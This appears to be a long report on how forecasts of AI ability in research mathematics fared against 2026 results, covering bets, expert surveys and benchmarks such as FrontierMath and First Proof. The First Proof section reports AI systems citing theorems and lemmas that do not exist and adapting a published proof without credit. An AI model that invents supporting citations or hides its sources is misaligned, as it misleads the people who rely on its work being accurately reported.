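Litt thought that models would probably be doing high-quality research within a couple of decades, and Besiroglu thought it would be sooner. They bet on whether, by March 2030, AI would be able to write number theory papers as good as those that *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, published in 2025. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, Besiroglu staked $250 and Litt agreed to pay $750 if he lost. Litt would break even on average if AI had a 25% chance of succeeding, so he presumably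 thought the chance was no higher than that. He expected AI to be involved in such a paper by 2030 but thought it "quite unlikely" to produce one on its own.

The other terms are in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025), a page where other people could bet on the same question. The AI would have to work without detailed mathematical guidance and could use up to $100,000 of computing per paper, which Litt explained was a rough estimate of what it costs to have a top mathematician write one. He would judge the result himself and intended to give Besiroglu the win if it was unclear. One success would not normally be enough, because the bet was about whether the best models could do research better than the best mathematicians, and a single paper could be luck. Litt made an exception for an autonomous proof of something like the Riemann hypothesis.

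Some of the people betting on the page were more sceptical than Litt. One put the probability in single digits, because the public models of the time made gross errors on any non-standard question, and an *Annals* paper might need 25 or more pages of unfamiliar argument without a mistake. Another calculated that a yes would mean AI could match the journal's annual output of about 40 papers for $4 million, at $100,000 each. For $400 million it could produce a hundred times as much, which this person guessed would be worth more than all the mathematics people do in a year. They concluded that a yes would basically mean an explosion in AI progress was already under way.

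The olympiad results of July 2025 did not change Litt's mind. In comments that Willison (2025) reposted, he wrote that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. Contestants spend about an hour and a half on each olympiad problem, while good research takes months or years. Litt thought AI would have the same difficulties in research that it has in many jobs, such as planning over long periods, staying consistent, and learning when rewards are unclear and data scarce, though he said some or all of these might be solved soon. Early in 2026, in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, he still rated the open problems that AI had solved at about the level of a middling or easy olympiad question.

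By February Litt expected to lose his bet. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes him explaining that he had misjudged both existing and upcoming models. He thought the misjudgment had shown more in the mood of his comments than in their content, which had been cautious. He still doubted that a model could invent a concept that opens up a new subject, but he did not think any part of research was mystically closed to machines. On 1 August OpenAI announced its ten results, and within days Litt conceded, more than three and a half years early.

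Be Giant's interviewer asked Litt what had changed. Litt had expected slower progress, and he had expected machines to do mathematics more as people do. He reasoned that a person who knew as much as the models would almost certainly do very good work. The models did not in 2025, so he inferred that they lacked some important abilities. Some of these turned out to be much easier to acquire than he had thought, and others unnecessary, because the models could compensate with abilities no human has. He had also assumed that a machine able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. In August 2026 he thought this "definitely not true", and described the machines' high-quality work as a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do.

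Litt conceded before the event had happened, saying that it would happen very soon. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis might not have settled the bet either, because Alpöge guided the work. A month after conceding, Litt wrote in *A beginning for mathematics* (2026) that it was hard to imagine the trend lasting another year, but that he expected it to.

Litt also lost a simpler bet. In December 2024 he bet Matt Schwartz $200, at even odds, that nobody would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026, and he came within six weeks of winning. As thezvi points out, he could easily have hedged by betting on a proof with someone else, because almost anyone would have given him much better odds.

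### Sceptics without a deadline

Some sceptics have made predictions that no single theorem can refute. In *How Not to Be Wrong* (2014), the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg wrote that mathematics would probably be fine unless machines surpassed people in everything. Mathematicians already see much of what was once research as calculation. Ellenberg thought that if machines took over more research, mathematicians would reclassify that as calculation too and move on.

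Yu Deng of the University of Chicago made a similar prediction in July 2026, just after winning a Fields Medal. He expected people to come up with theories and AI to fill in the technical details, with mathematicians redefining what counts as a technical detail as AI improved. This describes the past well, but it assumes there will always be something left that people do better, and Deng and Ellenberg's evidence for that is mostly that it has been true so far.

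Tsimerman, who won the same medal, told Understanding AI that AI would "very shortly" be robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians do now. When the reporter mentioned that colleagues thought machines would not be able to build theories, Tsimerman replied that people had said the same about contest problems, and then about research. He was about to join OpenAI's safety team, which gives him a professional interest in the subject but also suggests that he took his forecast seriously. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has predicted that machines will pull ahead of humans in mathematics in about a decade. A forecast of that length looked bold when Szegedy made it, but by mid-2026 it was on the slow side.

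Terence Tao has made more specific forecasts than most mathematicians. In 2023, according to AI Beat's *The Wrong First Move*, he predicted that the AI of 2026 would be a trustworthy co-author, and in spring 2026 he credited ChatGPT with a proof in one of his papers. He told Live Science, in *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, that within a few years AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures and settle some high-profile ones. The count had reached the hundreds by December 2026, so that forecast is on course.

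Tao was less accurate about the hardest problems. In March 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that combinations of people and AI would dominate mathematics "for a lot longer". He declined to name a year when autonomous AI would produce most of the progress, and Hvylya's *Human-AI hybrids will dominate math far longer than people think, Tao says* quotes his reason, that it would take further breakthroughs. Then, 35 days before Alpöge's announcement, he reportedly said that the Riemann hypothesis needed something beyond current AI and might be resolved in 2050. That quotation comes from a list of failed predictions that thezvi reprinted, so some context may be missing.

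Tao had said in March that a proof would need either a new kind of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked. This is compatible with Alpöge's account, in which the proof adapts a method that had worked on an easier, related problem and draws on a great deal of number theory. So Tao may have been right about what the problem required and wrong only in thinking that current AI could not help supply it. The proof also fits his forecast about people and AI working together.

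### Which way the errors lean

Simon and Newell's predictions were decades too early. Since 2000, nearly all the wrong predictions have been too late. Gowers, Litt and Tao all expected to wait longer than they did, and even Yudkowsky gave the olympiad gold only a 16% chance. Forecasters on the website Metaculus were still predicting that the Riemann hypothesis would be resolved in 2035 a week before the announcement.

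Some of this may be hindsight, since the extraordinary half-year before December 2026 makes every cautious forecast look bad. People also remember the predictions that came true. In July 2026 someone posting as "Myk" wrote that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved on 21 November, the day independent mathematicians confirmed Alpöge's proof. But this was part of a comic story in which the proof fits in a tweet and Gödel's theorem falls the following February. When enough people name dates, someone will be right. Optimists made mistakes too, though often about the present. Litt says that many claims about what models could do in early 2025 were badly overhyped at the time but have since come true.

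The early optimists and the sceptics of 2025 both made the mistake of judging machines as if they were people. A student who can prove theorems from *Principia* has a fair chance of learning to do research, so Simon and Newell had some reason to expect the same of their program, but its rules of thumb did not work for longer proofs. The sceptics had some reason to discount the models they were using, because a person who makes elementary errors in March is unlikely to write an outstanding paper the following summer. But developers can retrain a model in months. Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI told Understanding AI that mathematicians often comment on what AI can do now without considering where it is heading.

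The comparison is limited because Simon and Newell had a single program and no trend to extrapolate, while the sceptics of 2025 could see several years of rapid improvement and gave it too little weight. Szegedy extrapolated from games and came closest. One success doesn't prove the method, and Burnham thinks the evidence is still consistent with a limit on how original the machines can be. Tsimerman and Deng disagree about whether there is such a limit, and neither has given a date by which the other would have to concede.

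| Forecaster | Made in | Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1958 | A computer proves an important new theorem by 1968 | Missed by 28 to 58 years, depending on what counts as important |
| Gowers | 2000 | Computers overtake mathematicians within a century | Ahead of schedule for finding proofs |
| Ellenberg | 2014 | Mathematicians reclassify what machines take over and move on | No deadline; open |
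| Gowers | 2015 | Good chance that people are out of the game by 2100 | Open |
| Gowers | 2017 | Computers probably better at finding proofs within a small number of decades | Largely true of stated conjectures after nine years |
| Szegedy | 2019 or 2020 | Computers better at proving theorems within ten years | Largely true of stated conjectures, about three years early |
| Buzzard | 2020 | No push-button proof of the Riemann hypothesis within ten years | AI proof in 2026, with a mathematician steering |
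| Christiano; Yudkowsky | 2022 | 8% and 16% for AI olympiad gold by the end of 2025 | Happened in July 2025 |
| Tao | 2023 | The AI of 2026 is a trustworthy co-author | Broadly right |
| Litt, against Schwartz | 2024 | No proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026 | Litt lost with six weeks to go |
| Litt, against Besiroglu | 2025 | No autonomous *Annals*-level number theory papers by March 2030 | Litt conceded in August 2026, before it had happened |
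| Tao | 2025 | AI settles thousands of conjectures within a few years | Hundreds so far |
| Tao | March 2026 | People working with AI dominate mathematics for a lot longer | Open |
| Tsimerman | July 2026 | AI "very shortly" superhuman at mathematicians' current work | Open |
| Deng | July 2026 | People supply theories and AI the technical details | Open |
| Tao, as reported | October 2026 | Riemann hypothesis proved "maybe 2050" | Proved 35 days later |

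## Surveys of experts and forecasting panels

Selective memory distorts surveys less than individual predictions, because the organisers ask many people the same question at once and publish all the answers. In three surveys since 2016, AI researchers have answered questions about when AI would reach milestones in research mathematics, and a panel of experts and practised forecasters answered similar questions in 2025. Most respondents expected the milestones to take much longer than they did.

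### What AI researchers expected

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey sent in the spring of 2016 to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. About a fifth, 352 people, replied. Each respondent estimated when some of 32 milestones would become feasible. One milestone was for AI to "routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems that are publishable in top mathematics journals today", and to come up with the theorems itself. The 31 people asked about this milestone gave it a 50% chance within 43.4 years, or by about 2059, the latest date for any of the 32. Another 45 people gave AI a 50% chance within 33.8 years of matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates.

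A second survey followed in 2022 and a third in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third, which was sent to authors from six publication venues. 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%. Each respondent considered four of 39 tasks, so each task received about 250 estimates. A task counted as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

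In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to produce publishable theorems in 22 years, around 2045. The survey also added a milestone that sounds harder. An AI would be given a list of famous open problems, possibly including the Millennium Prize Problems, and would have to settle one with no further human help. The researchers expected this in 27 years, around 2050.

These two were the most distant of the 39 tasks. The researchers expected that in 17 years a robot would be able to wire a new house, and that in 19 years an AI would be able to do a machine-learning study and write it up for a leading conference. The order roughly matches how hard a person would find these jobs, and the researchers may have based it on that.

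OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the second and third surveys. Over the same period, the date by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047. Their forecasts for mathematics hardly changed. Grace and colleagues found a difference of less than a tenth of a year between the two surveys' answers on publishable theorems, with a margin of error of about seven years. The researchers may have been judging by the chatbots of 2023, which were bad at mathematics, as Buzzard's experiment with the primes showed.

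### How three answers become one curve

Half the respondents received three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, and estimated the year in which the task would have each chance of being feasible. The other half received three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimated the probability that the task would be feasible by each one. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a summary by the research group that ran the surveys, calls these the "fixed-probabilities" and "fixed-years" framings.

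The analysts then fitted a gamma curve to each person's three points. Gamma curves start at zero, rise, and level off towards 100%, and two adjustable numbers control how soon and how steeply they rise. The analysts averaged everyone's curves year by year, and the published date is when the average curve crosses 50%.

Suppose three people estimate when a task will be feasible. The first gives it a 90% chance within 10 years and 99% within 20, the second gives 30% and 50%, and the third gives 3% and 10%. The average is 41% at 10 years and 53% at 20, so the combined curve crosses 50% after about 17 years, even if none of the three named that date. A published figure of 27 years can therefore come from people who disagree widely, and the average curve still includes some chance that the task will be feasible much earlier.

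The two framings produce different curves even though they ask for the same information. For machines outperforming people at every task, the forecast reached 50% after 17 years among respondents who filled in the dates, and after 34 years among those who filled in the probabilities. Grace and colleagues had seen the same effect in the earlier surveys. They don't know which framing is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

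They also don't explain the effect. One possibility is that people asked about 10, 20 and 50 years infer that the answer lies somewhere on that scale, and doubters can give a low probability for each. When the question is when the chance will reach 90%, even doubters have to give a date.

Other changes of wording had a larger effect. Respondents asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people gave, as a group, a date of 2047. Those asked the same about every *occupation* gave 2116, although it is hard to see how machines could do every task and not every job.

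### The panel of 2025

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduces LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed about once a month since June 2025. Its 339 experts are computer scientists, AI company staff, economists and policy specialists. The panel also includes about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics.

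The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and members of the public to forecast the best AI score by the end of 2030 on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of very difficult, unpublished problems. The best score was 19% when the organisers wrote the question, and the median expert expected it to reach 75%. Murphy and colleagues count a score of 90% or more as saturating the test, and 23% of experts and 6% of the public had a central forecast that high.

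The panel also estimated the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the answers of 277 experts, collected between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The median estimate was 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Estimates varied widely. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave 30% or less and another quarter gave 81% or more.

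In their written reasons, optimistic panellists pointed to AI's gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July and to the ease of checking a proof. Many cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might need a year or a year and a half. Reporters later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes.

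Pessimists thought the problems needed new concepts and that language models could not supply them, and some wanted "entirely new architectures". One expert cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. Another doubted that anyone could train a model to surpass experts, because training needs problems whose answers can be scored. Hilton had made the same observation but drawn the opposite conclusion, arguing that mathematics could supply such problems automatically.

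The optimists were right about the main point. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026, less than a year after the survey closed. Hassabis had predicted roughly the right date, though a company other than his own solved it.

### One forecaster's reasoning

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains how he answered the Millennium question. He began with the definitions because their details can decide the outcome. AI counts as having "substantially" assisted only if most of a panel of five specialists would agree that its contribution was original, important and unlikely to exist without AI. Mayland noted that some people would interpret this standard more generously than others.

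Mayland took "solved" to mean that the Clay Institute accepts the solution. Under the institute's rules, a qualifying outlet must have published the solution, at least two years must have passed since publication, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. A yes by the end of 2027 would therefore require a solution to be published by the end of 2025, only a few months after his forecast, and the institute to approve it as soon as the two years had passed. He gave this a 2% probability.

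For the later dates, the forecaster looked at history. The seven Millennium problems had been open for roughly a century on average, and mathematicians had solved one. He wasn't sure how much AI's test scores mattered, since the problems need deep thought over very long periods. He also considered Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. Hassabis's statement influenced his forecast most, and he had to judge how seriously to take the head of an AI company.

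Mayland then considered why his forecast might turn out wrong. He might have believed too much hype or underestimated the machines, and he thought the second more likely because DeepMind's systems were not going to get worse. He settled on 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. For 2030, the panel's median superforecaster gave 20.5% and the median expert 20.4%. Mayland had expected others to give Hassabis's statement more weight, but thought the Clay rules might explain the difference.

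### "Solved" and "resolved as solved"

Even if a qualifying journal had published the Navier–Stokes solution on the day OpenAI announced it, the Clay Institute could not award the prize before September 2028. So on Mayland's reading, the panel's 2027 question will resolve as "no", even though AI solved a Millennium problem in 2026. The wording is slightly open to argument because it requires only credible reports from the institute that someone has found a solution, and the institute might say so before awarding a prize.

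Forecasters often grade themselves with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the 2027 question resolves as "no", Mayland's 2% scores 0.0004 and the median expert's 10% scores 0.01. If we ask instead whether AI would solve a problem by then, the same forecasts score 0.96 and 0.81, close to the worst possible score of 1. Mayland forecast the institute's procedure correctly, and he did not intend his number as a forecast of how soon the mathematics would be done.

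The question for 2030 is still uncertain in the same way. The institute decided to award the prize for the Poincaré conjecture more than seven years after the proof was published. A similar delay now would last until late 2033, so the official answer for 2030 would be "no". Mathematicians may accept the new proofs sooner because Lean can check them, but the two-year minimum still applies.

Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish the result. In June 2026 the median forecast was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance of a date before 2030. Only 17 people had contributed, so this is weak evidence of what forecasters in general believed.

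| Who answered | When | Milestone | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2016 | AI routinely produces and proves theorems fit for top journals | 50% by about 2059 | Partly reached: AI proves such theorems, but people choose nearly all the questions |
| AI researchers | 2023 | The same | 50% by about 2045 | The same |
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI solves a long-standing open problem without further human input | 50% by about 2050 | Reached in 2026 |
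| LEAP experts | 2025 | AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium problem | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Reached in September 2026, but the prize rules delay the official answer |
| Mayland | 2025 | The same | 2%, 40%, 80% | The same |
| LEAP experts | 2025 | AI scores at least 90% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030 | 23% of experts expected it | Almost certainly reached, since Epoch AI has declared a harder tier saturated |
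| Metaculus forecasters | June 2026 | AI independently solves a Millennium problem and a journal publishes it | Median December 2035 | AI solution in September 2026; the question also needs journal publication |

A single early event doesn't prove that a probability was wrong. The 2023 curve for machines doing every task reached 10% after four years and 50% after 24. If the curve for long-standing problems had a similar shape, the researchers gave what happened a bit less than a 10% chance. But if bad luck were the explanation, we would also expect some events to come later than forecast.

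Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress in subjects other than mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. A model reached that score soon after the survey closed in December 2025. An earlier study by the institute found that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three older tests, including one in mathematics.

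### Did the wording cause the misses?

Wording clearly changes the answers, so it could have made the forecasts look worse than what respondents believed. For machines doing every task, the framing that produced earlier dates gave 17 years, compared with 24 for the two framings combined. If the effect were the same for long-standing mathematical problems, that framing alone would have given about 19 years instead of 27, which is still in the 2040s.

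Forecasts also depend on the list of possible answers. On a play-money market called *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, traders chose among periods of about five years and gave 31% to 2025–2029. Traders on a near-identical market, which offered the same first period but much longer ones after it, gave that period 55%. People tend to spread their probability over whatever options they see, which may explain the gap. Both markets were small, though, and the prices may come from different dates.

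The two-year wait in the Clay rules may explain some of the low forecasts in LEAP, which reports that many of the people who gave them mentioned it. But anyone who applied the rule strictly should have put the chance for 2027 close to zero, as Mayland did, and the median expert gave 10%. Many panellists must therefore have been forecasting the mathematics and not the institute's decision, so the wording doesn't explain their forecasts. For 2030 we can't separate the two, since a person who gave 10% may have expected a solution by 2028 and a slow committee.

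The organisers asked panellists what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI, and at first reported the average answer as the chance of rapid progress. But someone certain that progress will be slow could still expect a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid progress". After readers objected, the institute revised its report and its post, *Introducing LEAP*.

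### Base rates from human history

Mathematicians solved one Millennium problem in the 25 years after the prizes began, a rate of 4% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one more solution would have been about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The median expert's forecasts for AI were 10%, 20% and 60%. The first two are almost exactly what we would expect if people kept solving the problems at the same rate and AI took part in every solution.

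This may be a coincidence. LEAP's optimists mostly ignored base rates, while many of its pessimists relied on them, and a median can fall anywhere between the two groups. The calculation also depends heavily on the starting date, and Mayland pointed out that the problems are much older than the prizes. One solution among seven problems, each open for about a century, gives only a 4% chance of another by 2030.

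Neither figure was very informative about machines. The historical rate describes small communities of specialists who each spent years on a few ideas, so it gives no information about thousands of agents working tirelessly on the same problem. Base rates are useful when the future resembles the past, and the question was whether AI would make the future of mathematics different from its past. The experts who gave a probability of 80% or more for 2040 had noticed this, but even most of them expected it to take longer.

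### Would other people have done better?

The AI researchers knew about machine learning but not necessarily about research mathematics or forecasting. LEAP's organisers recruited more widely and found little difference between the forecasts of different kinds of experts. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between these groups (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Superforecasters, experts and the public also gave similar answers to the Millennium question.

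A good forecasting record didn't help either. Murphy and colleagues had earlier accuracy scores for some members of the public, and on the Millennium question the less accurate forecasters tended to expect faster progress, though the association was weak. This fits the idea that habits that work in geopolitical forecasting, such as staying close to the base rate, are a handicap when something is changing quickly.

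None of these surveys polled mathematicians as a group, but Litt and Tao made much the same mistake, so there is no strong reason to think mathematicians would have done better. Where the AI researchers had studied made a bigger difference to their forecasts. In the 2016 survey, those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected machines to surpass people at every task in 30 years, while those with degrees from North America expected it to take 74. Even 30 years would have been too long a forecast for proving theorems.

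The closest forecasts, including Hassabis's remark, came from people who ran AI companies. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that AI would match Nobel laureates in most disciplines, including mathematics, by 2027. Company leaders could see unreleased models that outsiders could not, but they also had money to raise, and some of their forecasts were poor. In December 2024, for example, Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. Outsiders in 2025 had good reason to discount such statements, but should not have discounted them all equally.

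### What the forecasts leave open

The panel's Millennium question covers only the first problem that AI helps to solve. AI has now helped to solve two, which leaves the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, the Hodge conjecture, P versus NP, and the Yang–Mills problem. The panel's probabilities are not forecasts of when any of these will be solved, and the four may differ greatly in difficulty.

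LEAP's experts updated some of their broader forecasts in April and May 2026, before the summer's mathematical results. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), they gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming that happens, their median date was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. The definition requires AI to outperform strong professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical, so machines could overtake mathematicians decades earlier. The survey is also another example of how quickly near-term forecasts go out of date. Experts expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The evaluation group METR measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

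The oldest mathematical milestone in these surveys has been only partly met. In both the 2016 and 2023 surveys, it required AI to come up with publishable theorems as well as prove them, and the researchers surveyed in 2023 expected this around 2045. That forecast could yet prove right, because people still choose nearly all the questions that machines answer. But the same researchers expected AI to take five years longer to solve a long-standing problem, and it did so within three years of the survey.

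## Set tests: competition problems, FrontierMath and First Proof

Much of the trouble with the forecasts came from disagreement over what would count as success. The organisers of a test decide that in advance and give every entrant the same questions. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) states the general claim as a template, in which some AI tools will do some research tasks in some fields, at some expense and with some rate of success. Tests can supply numbers for several of these unspecified terms.

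### Competition problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems. They write full proofs, and markers award up to 7 points for each, so a perfect score is 42. The problems need ingenuity but no university mathematics. Roughly the top tenth of contestants win gold.

AI went from primary-school mathematics to this level in about four years. According to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, OpenAI's researchers celebrated five years ago when a model scored 55% on simple word problems. Children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. In 2023 the company's best model got 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance test. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry scored 28 at the Olympiad,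 enough for silver, although people translated the problems into Lean for them and some solutions took up to three days. According to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, a general-purpose reasoning model scored 35 in July 2025, which was the cut-off for gold. A DeepMind model matched it. Both worked in ordinary language within the time limit, solved five problems and failed the sixth.

The Olympiad allows a direct comparison because people sit it too, and in 2025 a couple of dozen school students still outscored the machines. But the committee picks problems with short solutions that use familiar techniques, and decades of past papers are available for practice. Litt's complaint that good research takes months rather than an hour and a half applies to the whole format.

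### FrontierMath

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) describes FrontierMath, a test run by Epoch AI, as several hundred unpublished problems that take specialists hours or days. Every answer is a whole number or a formula, so a program can mark it, whereas Olympiad answers are proofs and need human markers. Epoch AI keeps nearly all the problems secret, so the solutions stay out of models' training text.

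The drawback is that the program checks only the answer, so on FrontierMath a model that works out small cases, guesses a pattern and happens to be right gets full marks. Mathematicians want a proof before they trust a pattern, because one that holds in small cases can fail later. For example, if we mark points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, one, two, three, four and five points cut the disc into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. The number seems to double each time, but six points give at most 31. The format also excludes most theorems, because a problem like "prove that every such shape has this property" has no number for an answer.

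FrontierMath's Tier 4 contains its hardest problems, a few of which could take a specialist weeks or months. When Epoch AI introduced the tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By 11 October, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro had solved 6 of 48 problems and a Google model had solved 5, according to Newsinfo's Russian report *ИИ решает задачи, на которые учёные тратят месяцы* (2025). In September 2026, fourteen months after the tier was introduced, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

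OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath and has access to some of its problems and solutions, which is an obvious reason for suspicion. But Google's model was only one problem behind OpenAI's in October 2025, so the access probably didn't help OpenAI much at that point.

### First Proof's trial run

A high score on FrontierMath doesn't establish that a model can write a proof specialists would accept. Eleven mathematicians started First Proof to test whether models can. In February 2026 they published ten questions from their own unfinished papers, in fields from algebraic topology to numerical linear algebra. They had a proof of each, about five pages or less, that had never appeared online or in a talk, so models could search the internet freely without finding the answer. Anyone could try the questions for a week before the mathematicians released their proofs. Most of the questions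 were lemmas, and many wouldn't have been worth publishing alone.

Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that five of OpenAI's proofs and six from DeepMind's Aletheia agent appeared to be correct, although experts disagreed about one of the six. Together the companies solved as many as eight of the ten problems, at least partly, so both solved only about three of the same ones. Publicly available models proved only two in the organisers' own trials, and a week of outside efforts, some using networks of models that checked one another, added one more.

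The results were hard to interpret. Google said that nobody had intervened in its agent's work. OpenAI admitted that its process fell short of a proper evaluation, and that for some problems its staff had chosen the best of several attempts. Nobody formally graded the proofs. Litt complained that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage", in which a crucial mistake might be hidden inside a long calculation.

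### Thirty referees

The organisers ran everything themselves in the second round. Under the conditions in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), entrants could use only models that the public could buy by 28 May 2026. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to return its proofs, with no further contact and no limit on computing. The organisers published the code, logs and costs. They turned down offers to test companies' unreleased models, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences.

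The organisers also tested several models on the candidate problems in April, with a 30-minute limit. None of the models solved any of the ten problems eventually used. The set therefore left out lemmas that an ordinary model could prove quickly, though a working mathematician would have plenty of these.

Four systems took part. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The others were harnesses, programs that call a model many times to divide up a problem, try different approaches and check the results. Thirty specialists graded the proofs in June, mostly at a meeting at Harvard, with the systems identified only by animal names. Two or three referees read each proof, and the editors gave it one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. An error counted as minor if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without a second review.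 A correct proof passed no matter how badly it was written.

| System in June 2026 | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot harness (UCLA) | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil has only nine verdicts because a fault on OpenAI's side left it with no answer to one problem. Momus, which relied on a Google model, also had technical faults. Across the four systems, 17 of 39 proofs passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing proof. UCLA's harness cost about forty times as much as ChatGPT and passed on the same five problems. ProofCouncil's spending did bring some benefit, including a proof about randomly disturbed heat flow that impressed the referees. Three mathematicians had needed four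 or five weeks to solve that problem. ProofCouncil found a different argument and proved a slightly stronger intermediate result than theirs.

The time people had spent on a problem was a poor guide to how well the AI systems would do on it. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy estimated that their problem, about lattices built from trees, had taken them four or five months of serious effort. Two systems produced essentially flawless proofs, and ChatGPT's cost $11. Larry Guth had spent about a third of his working time for two weeks on a question about stretching four-dimensional boxes, and every system failed to solve it.

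Closeness to published work was a better guide. In 2025 Richard Schwartz published a proof that a smooth paper Möbius band, a strip joined into a loop with a half twist, must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof he posed a version for surfaces made of flat triangles that can stretch. He wrote beforehand that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that didn't resemble his own. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his proof, and two of them never cited his paper. They kept his labels for the parts of the diagram. The referees noted that a journal would have treated this as plagiarism if a person had done it. However, ProofCouncil's construction for the second half of the problem surprised them.

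Nature concluded that the systems fell short of top mathematicians. This was partly built into the test, which included only problems that some mathematician had already solved. But each author had answered only one question, in their own speciality, and probably no mathematician could have answered all ten in a day.

### What was wrong with the failed proofs

Abouzaid and colleagues found that many solutions gave meticulous detail on the routine parts and little on the hard step. One proof that passed included an explanation of why (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1. A rejected proof about tropical geometry had pages of easy material but only a vague paragraph about "standard arguments" for the crucial point.

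The AI systems often invented support for their proofs. On Guth's problem, ChatGPT quoted a theorem from one of Guth's earlier papers and deduced the result directly from it. The paper contains no such theorem, and a referee pointed out that the supposed quotation matched the statement to be proved. On a probability question, ChatGPT and the UCLA harness both based their proofs on a lemma they credited to the literature. The referees couldn't find the lemma in any of the cited papers, and they constructed a counterexample to UCLA's version. On another problem, Momus invented a definition and cited a paper for it that was written before the concept existed in that setting.

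Some mistakes were subtler. In the heat-flow problem, ChatGPT cited a real result but claimed that it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", meaning everywhere except on a set too small to affect any probability. The whole difficulty of the problem lay in this difference. The referees thought that a non-specialist would have struggled to spot the error.

Other proofs went wrong in more ordinary ways. Momus twice tried to prove the opposite of the true result. For Guth's problem it also relied on inequalities that couldn't hold, because enlarging the boxes by a factor c multiplies one side by c⁴ and the other by c⁵. UCLA's system proved an easier theorem than the one Guth had set. A few rejected solutions included a statement that they were incomplete.

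The probability question was awkward to grade because even its authors had not answered it in full. It concerns coins that each land heads with probability p and carry weights adding up to 1. The problem is to find the values of p for which, whatever the weights, there is a chance of at least p that the heads carry at least p of the total weight. The problem's authors could prove this for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, through a connection to a partly proved conjecture in combinatorics, and they suspect that it holds up to 1/3. ProofCouncil missed that connection but proved the claim for p = 1/k and, apparently for the first time, for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. The referees passed this partial answer with minor revisions.

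### The third round

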